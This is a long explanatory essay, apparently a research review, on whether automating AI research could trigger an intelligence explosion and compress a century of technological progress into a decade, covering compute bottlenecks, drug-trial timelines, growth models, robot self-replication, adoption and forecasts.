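If the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor is below 1, research effort has a ceiling when compute is fixed. Automation could still bring a one-time jump in progress, but progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find and effort stayed near the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

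If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the outcome again depends on whether r, the return to research effort, is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of research inputs contributes to the loop. If computing accounts for two-thirds of those inputs, r then has to be above 3 instead of 1.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. They compared computing per employee with the ratio of salaries to the rental price of chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make thinking a good substitute for experiments.

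The second version of the model differs only in assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so research depends on how many of these the company can afford. Such experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest runs grow 100-fold, each experiment costs ten times as much. Companies kept spending more on computing anyway, which suggests that they could not replace these experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

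The data are too weak to settle the matter. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

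The second estimate depends more heavily on this assumption. If the ratio is constant, every company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance is being estimated. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". But they also see a problem with the first, because accounting for training compute should not have changed the result if the first version was right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

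### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers can learn from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results favour the pessimistic assumption. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so researchers who tested only small models would have greatly underestimated it.

Developers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain of this kind would not remove the limit on experiments, because the number the company could run would then stay the same while its automated researchers kept multiplying.

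More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit either if experiments have to keep up with frontier models. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for an experiment also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as large, and the next experiment has to be relevant to that larger model.

Automated researchers would therefore have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs. Chan and colleagues think it plausible that more research would improve these predictions. They also suggest that AI could move towards approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments.

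### Work that must happen in order

Even with unlimited chips, a company might be unable to use all its researchers at once. The usual equation doesn't include this limit. With λ at 0.75, it implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, which would fit a year's progress into 17 minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it is implausible that adding workers could speed up research without limit. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. The exponent λ does not capture this limit. It reduces the benefit of each doubling of the workforce, but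 every further doubling still speeds up research by the same proportion.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at once. Research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

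He distinguishes three cases, and the earlier equation gives rough numbers for them if r is 1.4. If the number of researchers who can work usefully at once doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, the feedback is as strong as before. If that number rises by 65 to 100 percent, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At 65 percent, automation might raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate any further, and below 65 percent, progress would slow down.

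Past growth rates cannot show which case applies, because the research workforce has rarely grown fast enough to reach such a ceiling. AI might raise the ceiling a lot at first, because copies of a model can share code and experiment logs, and a new copy can start with all the information another copy has. People lose much more time to coordination. Under Brooks's law, the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size, as ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form about 500,000. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this law to teams of people and AI.

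But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, and he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to how confidently people predict when it will happen.

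### Training runs that last for months

Training a model also takes time that extra researchers cannot eliminate, because some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell argues that more chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but that shortening each experiment requires technical advances such as faster chips.

If a training run takes three months, a company can complete only four in a row each year. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and all further gains have to come through new runs. To progress ten times as fast, the company would have to make each run nearly 16 times as efficient as the last.

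Companies have some ways around this. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can keep improving a model after its main training run. Companies can also use efficiency gains to shorten the run. A company that made training ten times as efficient could reach the old level of ability in nine days instead of three months, though it would give up the more capable model that three months of training could produce.

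According to Ord, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training. He expects training time, like other generation times, to reach a minimum, but nobody has direct evidence of how short that minimum might be.

### Judgment, debugging and lossy self-improvement

The argument so far assumes that AI can do all the research. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected AI to be worse at coming up with good research ideas than at carrying them out. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both.

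The competition to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible gives some support to this view. METR's agents soon ran out of easy improvements, but when METR (2026) sorted the record-setting changes by depth and origin, it found that people had contributed deep ideas and breakthroughs. Some changes were as shallow as upgrading a software library, but others were inventions, such as Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training.

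AI models are also still weak at debugging. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that weaknesses like these will prevent runaway self-improvement. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to reduce the gain from each pass through the feedback loop. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

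Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text more accurately is not always more useful, and most of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last few percent without damaging other abilities. He recalls that during his doctorate people were enthusiastic about "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

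He also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People will also still decide who gets the chips, and he thinks companies are unlikely to let agents control billions of dollars of computing entirely on their own.

Some of these reasons are more durable than others. The limit on how many tasks a person can invent would disappear if AI systems chose the tasks, although Lambert expects them to run into a similar limit. Company leaders could give agents more computing, and competition might push them to. The gap between improving a number and improving a model is harder to close, because it depends on abilities that developers do not yet know how to measure.

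His forecast of roughly linear progress is also hard to test, because the same AI progress could look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord notes that chess programs have improved about linearly in Elo, the usual rating system, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Tasks that only people can do limit research less as they become a smaller share of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks, a growing share of which AI can do. The table shows the most research a company could do with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what its staff could do alone. It assumes that staff move to the tasks AI cannot do.

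| Share of tasks only people can do | If tasks cannot make up for each other | With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 130,000 |

The ceiling is much higher in the last column because doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another. Progress can keep accelerating without full automation as long as the ceiling rises fast enough. With Tadepalli's elasticity, that requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to cut the share of tasks that only people can do by more than about 24 percent, for example from 10 percent to below 7.6 percent.

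But automating more tasks is not enough. If the number of chips is fixed and the software does not become more efficient, each newly automated task takes computing power away from the others. For progress to keep accelerating, Tadepalli therefore requires the returns for both the spread of automation and efficiency to be above 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so either could fall short. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

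This is the best quantitative reply to Lambert, since it suggests that AI is taking over tasks quickly enough. However, Tadepalli measures the spread of automation with METR's time horizons, which come from software and research tasks that evaluators can score. If AI is improving more slowly at choosing research directions than at completing such tasks, he has overestimated how fast the share of work left to humans is shrinking. His model also leaves out the need for computing to run experiments and training, a constraint that could only make acceleration harder.

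Chan and colleagues cite a related result by Davidson and co-authors, who model software and hardware research together. In that model, automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

### Where AI can check its own work

AI will probably take over tasks fastest in fields like mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning can use quick, reliable feedback. This feedback also makes developers less dependent on demonstrations by experts, who may struggle to show a system how to do something better than they can.

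Much of AI research provides quick, clear feedback, whereas an experiment in biology may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. But some questions in AI research also take a long time to answer, such as whether a new design will work at frontier scale or whether people will find a model more useful.

Ord argues that performance may level off in areas without automatic feedback, even if computing power becomes effectively unlimited. In five of the interviews with AI researchers, participants said the quality or quantity of data limits AI's ability to contribute to research. Data limits could therefore stop the loop if research depends heavily on abilities that AI cannot practise with automatic feedback. If research does not depend heavily on them, the loop could continue, with AI improving much faster at work that can be checked automatically than at everything else.

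### Telling the limits apart

Acceleration would not last if experiments had to grow with frontier models and extra thinking could not replace them. It would also not last if AI stopped taking over new tasks while people still did a substantial part of the work. Limits on parallel work would delay a lasting acceleration, or prevent it if coordination improved too slowly. A minimum training time would cap the speed of progress, possibly at a level far above today's.

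Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive with human staff, so they suggest using AI agents instead. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, so that the greater difficulty of later discoveries does not distort the comparison.

A company could combine these ideas by running four versions of one project for a month. The first would have the usual number of agents and amount of computing power for experiments, the second ten times the agents, the third ten times the computing power, and the fourth ten times both.

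| What brings much more progress | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| Ten times the agents alone | Neither computing nor coordination, at this scale |
| Ten times the computing, or only both together | Experimental compute |
| Nothing, even both together | Work that must happen in order, poor coordination or poor judgment |

Further trials could distinguish between the explanations in the last row. If an extra month helped much more than extra agents, the steps probably had to be done in order. If progress recovered when a few experienced researchers chose what to try, the agents probably lacked judgment. Giving the agents better coordination tools would test the remaining explanation, that they coordinated poorly.

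The company would also have to repeat the project with models of different sizes to see whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments. Outsiders could run the small versions on something like NanoGPT, but only a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could check whether the ideas that work best in small experiments still work best at full scale.

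## Would abundant AI research labour speed up the rest of technology tenfold?

Abundant AI research labour could speed up mathematics and software tenfold or more, because computers can check many of the results. Most other technologies depend on laboratories, factories or patients, so more thinking helps only if it can shorten or replace the physical work. A tenfold speedup of the whole economy would probably require robots that can do most manual jobs, and it would appear in productivity statistics only after people had started using the new inventions.

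### What would hold back a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the best-known case for very fast scientific progress in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of AI systems that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He then asks what would limit them. Research that is short of other inputs may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots.

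Amodei names four limits in biology. The first is the speed of the physical world, since cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. The second is noisy and incomplete data. When Amodei measured proteins in cells, he could not tell which cells a protein came from, or which part of the cell. The third is the complexity of living things, which makes it hard to change one process without disturbing others. The fourth is the rules and paperwork people impose, especially on clinical trials.

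Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time and treats only the laws of physics as absolute. For example, AI might develop a test in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals.

He still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, because he thinks AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often as biologists do now. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

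His evidence is that the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody expected much from, and some could have come much earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

This evidence is suggestive, but other explanations fit it too. Successful scientists attract money and talented staff, which would help them succeed again even if skill mattered less. Amodei says biologists knew of CRISPR for 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. But in the 1980s they had found only the repeated DNA sequences, and they did not show by experiment that these were part of an immune system until 2007. Cleverer biologists might have worked this out sooner, but they would still have had to do the experiments.

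Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into one year, since nearly every experiment would have to work the first time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. Each round of experiments takes a certain amount of time however clever the researchers are, but the number they can run in parallel has no obvious limit.

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for the whole decade. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that extra intelligence will matter less and less as other factors limit progress. The objection is stronger in mathematics, where there are few other limits, than in medicine.

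### One drug, from idea to approval

In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues estimated how long each stage of developing a typical drug takes. The second column of the table gives their figures. The third illustrates how much time would remain if all thinking were instant, assuming that thinking now takes up half of the first and last stages and three to six months of each trial.

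| Stage | Typical years | Years without thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 trial, for safety in a small group | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Phase 2 trial, for first signs that the drug works | 2.5 | 2 |
| Phase 3 trial, in a large group | 2.5 | 2 |
| Application, review and launch | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.25 |

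Infinitely fast thinking would make this drug's development only about one and a half times as fast. Even if AI delivered a perfect molecule on the first day, with all the laboratory work done, trials and review would still take eight years.

Better thinking could help more by preventing failures. By Paul and colleagues' figures, about 12 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI could predict which ones would work, the same number of trials would produce more than eight times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. That is close to Amodei's tenfold speedup. But the first of these drugs would arrive after eight or nine years, too late to add much within the decade.

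Amodei's forecast therefore also depends on shorter trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a large study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a drug that works really well to take about a year from start to finish.

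The COVID-19 vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was spreading so widely that thousands of people in the trials were exposed within weeks, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia can't show whether it works until some of the people who don't take it develop dementia. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing are especially difficult for this reason, and hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will give earlier results.

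Trial length matters even more when one discovery depends on the results of another. If researchers take 13.5 years to develop a drug and learn from it, a century has room for about seven such rounds. At 9.25 years per round, a decade has room for one. If Amodei is right that a drug can take about a year, a decade has room for nearly ten, so it could hold a century's worth of learning.

### Fields that can do without a laboratory

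The same calculation gives very different results in different fields. The table uses round numbers within the ranges Amodei gives for biology, and adds a computer calculation for comparison.

| Way of testing an idea | Time for one test | Successive tests in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or proof that a computer can check | 1 hour | 88,000 |
| An experiment on cells | 2 weeks | 260 |
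| An animal study | 6 months | 20 |
| A human trial | 2.5 years | 4 |
| A study of long-term health | 20 years | 0 |

Experimental physics can be as slow as medicine, since a new particle accelerator takes many years to build. Mathematics is at the other extreme, and is where AI advanced most visibly in 2026. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. But these problems have known answers, so solving them is not the same as making a discovery.

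In October, OpenAI offered evidence that AI can make discoveries when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are related to how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

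A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is new and important. If each manuscript took an expert a month, 722 manuscripts would take 60 years of expert work. Mathematicians could therefore have far more correct theorems than they can absorb, and theorems that nobody has absorbed may not count as progress.

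The evidence from biology is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If the group is right, the case may show that AI can draw useful conclusions from years of laboratory work, but not that it can make discoveries without that work.

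### When growth would feed on itself

Faster research makes an economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic feedback loop with the loops inside research. They ask when the combination would make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In their model, this depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas become harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does.

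A simplified version shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks people used to do in every sector, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Research effort in every field then rises by f percent. Chips improve by f percent times r for chip research, and software by f percent times r for software research. Production rises by f percent, plus a further amount because technology in general improves, and the extra income buys more chips. Better chips, better software and more chips all add to AI labour, so the first 1 percent leads to a further increase of:

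f × (r for chips + r for software + r for other technology ÷ labour's share + 1) percent

Dividing by labour's share accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy accumulates. If the further increase is above 1 percent, growth is explosive because each round of growth is larger than the last.

Bloom and colleagues' history of computer chips implies an r of about 5, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. For software, r is about 1, and for the whole economy it is about 0.3, or 0.5 after dividing by a labour share of 60 percent. These and the final 1 add up to 7.5, so growth is explosive if f is above 1 ÷ 7.5, or 13 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports the same threshold for its model.

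Chips account for two-thirds of the total in this version. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. Automating 8 percent of tasks falls short of the threshold but is enough to double the long-run growth rate, because each round of increases is then about 60 percent as large as the one before.

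Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere. In the simplified version, software alone contributes 1, exactly enough to keep the loop going, and the other sectors raise the total to about 1.3. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, but the result shows how fast growth accelerates in the model.

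These results depend heavily on chips remaining as easy to improve as they were between 1971 and 2014. Davidson and colleagues also caution that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. But their most important assumption is about the tasks AI does not do.

### Why infinite software might add 1 percent to output

Past automation seems hard to reconcile with a threshold of 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines did a third of the tasks in the American private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines had therefore taken over about 70 percent of the tasks that people still did in 1950, but growth did not explode.

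Jones and Tonetti attribute this to weak links. If every task is essential, the tasks that improve most slowly limit overall progress, however good machines become at the others. As Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, "Computers can invert matrices at lightning speed", but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same kind of measure that Whitfill and Wu estimated for researchers and computing. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

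(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The table applies their formula to software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of it. The last column gives the share of the economy that would have to be infinitely automated to multiply productivity by three and a half, the increase that defines "a century in a decade".

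| Elasticity between tasks | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | Share needed for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 71% |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 34% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | Any share |

The first row is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half instead of a fifth, which is still far short of a century of progress.

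MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the physical 30 percent of research does not grow, and they make a tenfold allowance for this. By the same formula, that allowance is enough only if more thinking can keep substituting for missing laboratories, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1.

| Elasticity between thinking and physical research | Most that unlimited thinking could multiply research effort by |
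|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 37 |
| 0.85 | 900 |
| 1 | No limit |

Making a century of progress in a decade would require about a thousandfold increase in research effort. If the elasticity is much below 0.85, no number of AI researchers could achieve that increase using today's laboratories. The world would also need many more laboratories, or AI would have to find ways to get much more out of the existing ones.

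Nobody has measured this elasticity for research as a whole, and it probably differs between fields and over time. Amodei argues that intelligence gradually produces ways around other limits, which implies that the elasticity is low at first and rises later. A biologist without mice this month cannot replace them by thinking harder, but over several years biologists might develop a test that needs no mice.

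### Six years or forty

The two economic models therefore differ mainly in the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues set it at 1, so AI's tasks keep the same share of the economy's costs however cheap they become, and each doubling of AI labour raises output by the same percentage. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, so that share falls as AI improves, and each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the last.

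Jones and Tonetti also model automation that spreads over time. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth leads to more ideas. They run the model once with machines improving at the past rate for private business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving at the past rate for the computer industry.

| Model | Elasticity | What AI takes over | Result |
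|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 | All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | Infinite output within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, business as usual | 0.3 | Further tasks at the historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | 0.3 | Further tasks at the computer industry's pace | Growth near 10% a year in 2040, infinite output before 2060 |

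The last row assumes that machines can eventually do everything. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth rises for a while and then falls back to about half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

In the computer-pace case, income per person nearly quadruples during the 2040s, from about 2.4 times its old trend in 2040 to 7.4 times in 2050. That is close to a century of progress in a decade, although part of it comes from having more machines rather than better technology. On these assumptions, weak links delay this rapid progress by about 20 years but don't prevent it.

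Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. The remaining question is how fast AI takes over new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income stays constant, growth per person is roughly 0.5 percent plus 1.4 times the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. For growth to reach 13 percent a year, that share would have to shrink by about 9 percent a year. It initially shrinks by 1.7 percent a year in their business-as-usual case and by 4 percent in their computer-pace case. At 9 percent, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2033.

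Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come much earlier than Jones will consider, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The fastest scenario it discusses, from another version of Jones's paper, reached 13 percent by then. The model's results vary considerably between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier version in which output was only 4 percent higher in 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

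The historical data behind the model are also fragile. There are no statistics on which tasks machines have taken over since 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

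Even perfect data on past automation might not answer the question, because engineers built a separate machine for each task, whereas one AI model can take over many kinds of office work at once. But a model that can do every office job still cannot rewire an old building or run a kindergarten, tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. Their warning about weak links is therefore most convincing for physical work, though whether it holds there depends on how capable robots become.

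### Robots that build robots

In an industrial explosion, human labour would no longer limit production, so output could grow as fast as the machines could reproduce themselves.

How fast a stock of machines that needed no workers could grow depends on how much the machines produce each year relative to their cost, and on how much of that output goes into building more of them. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with a capital stock worth two and a half years of output. A fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. At those rates, a stock of such machines, if otherwise as productive as today's capital, would grow by 3 percent a year and take 23 years to double. If all their output went into more machines, the stock would grow by 35 percent a year and double in a little over two years.

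Davidson and Hadshar (2025) are more optimistic in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI first to raise physical output, perhaps tenfold within a few years, by directing human workers better. Fully automated factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. To do so, they would have to produce goods worth slightly more than their own cost each year, about 2.6 times as much per dollar as capital produces today. This might be achievable, since much of today's capital consists of houses and roads that produce no machines, and automated factories could run day and night.

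Ten yearly doublings would turn ten million robots into ten billion. If each used 500 watts on average, they would need 5 terawatts, more than the average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity the world now generates. The number of power plants and the supply of metals would have to grow along with the robots. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time is spent on exploration, finance and permits, so faster machines would shorten only part of it.

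A single product can grow quickly while it is small because its makers can draw workers, electricity and money from the rest of the economy. Chip makers and data centre developers did this to expand the world's stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. The whole economy cannot grow this way because it has no other source of workers, electricity and money.

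Permission to build may be the hardest limit to predict. Residents have already blocked data centres, and if the number of factories doubled every year, they would need far more land. A government that wanted growth badly enough could approve building much faster than democracies usually do. The fastest growth might then happen in a few places that allow it, while the world average would be much lower.

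### From invention to use

A new technology raises productivity only when people use it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption may keep people doing research jobs that AI could already do. The same is true of almost every other job.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption sets the pace of AI's impact. They distinguish adoption from inventing AI methods and developing products, and they expect it to take decades because organisations and laws have to change too. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

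They also think the outside world limits how fast AI itself can become useful. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the reasoning in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Developers must wait for those failures, and the public may not want to take part while the system still makes mistakes.

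The argument is strongest where mistakes can kill people or where many organisations have to change together. It is weaker where one company can both invent and use a technology, as AI companies do with their own coding tools. AI could also do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, training staff and preparing applications to regulators. Amodei notes that doctors and patients usually take up new drugs once somebody has developed them, so slow adoption may matter less in medicine than slow trials.

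Software is the best place to look for early effects, since AI writes it well and it costs almost nothing to distribute. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gap between the increases in coding and releases is about what Amdahl's law would predict if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would make the whole about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because the 180 percent increase in coding is the top of a range. Better AI could close this gap by taking over testing, design and the rest of the work. Increasing downloads is harder, since users have limited time and may not want 30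 percent more programs. Some of the new software may still be valuable to small groups. For example, a tool that a company writes for itself never appears in download figures.

Forecasts based on AI's effects on existing jobs are low. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. In one, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and in the other it adds 0.7. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require annual growth nearly 12 points above the usual rate. But both forecasts predate AI systems that can do days of work on their own, and neither describes a world in which AI does most research.

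Slow adoption would also delay the benefits of a century of progress. Suppose AI produced a hundred years' worth of inventions at an even rate over ten years, and each took 20 years to spread steadily through the economy. At the end of the decade, the average invention would be five years old and a quarter of the way through its spread, so the economy would have absorbed about 25 years' worth of progress. If each invention took five years to spread, the figure would be about 75 years.

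## How likely do researchers and forecasters think it is?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do researchers' work run from 2028 to the end of the century, largely because the forecasters answered different questions. To forecast a century in a decade by way of an intelligence explosion, someone would need three probabilities:

1. AI fully automates AI research by a given date.
2. AI progress then accelerates.
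3. A century of technological progress follows within ten years.

Many people have forecast when automation will happen. Estimates of the chance of acceleration come from one very small survey and from models with uncertain inputs. Nobody has made a good forecast of the chance of a century of progress if both automation and acceleration happen.

### Different events, different dates

The boldest numerical forecast comes from Anthropic co-founder Clark. In *Automating AI Research*, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30 percent chance for 2027.

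He relies on public tests of the skills that AI research needs. In one, AI systems have to reproduce the results of published papers using the original code. The best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In another, AI systems train small models further to improve the small models' test scores. By early 2026, the AI systems achieved about half the improvement that human researchers had.

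Clark's main doubt is whether AI is creative enough. Mathematicians had a Google model attempt about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and they found only one interesting. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have since weakened this doubt for mathematics, but it still applies to choosing research directions, where no computer can check the answer. If automation has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency.

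In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project described a faster course, in which AI automates its own research and goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the group considered this the single most likely course of events but that its median dates were later. Todd also cites the group's own assessment that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the end of the scenario's 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the scenario depends on a sharp acceleration in its last year, which the comparison doesn't cover yet.

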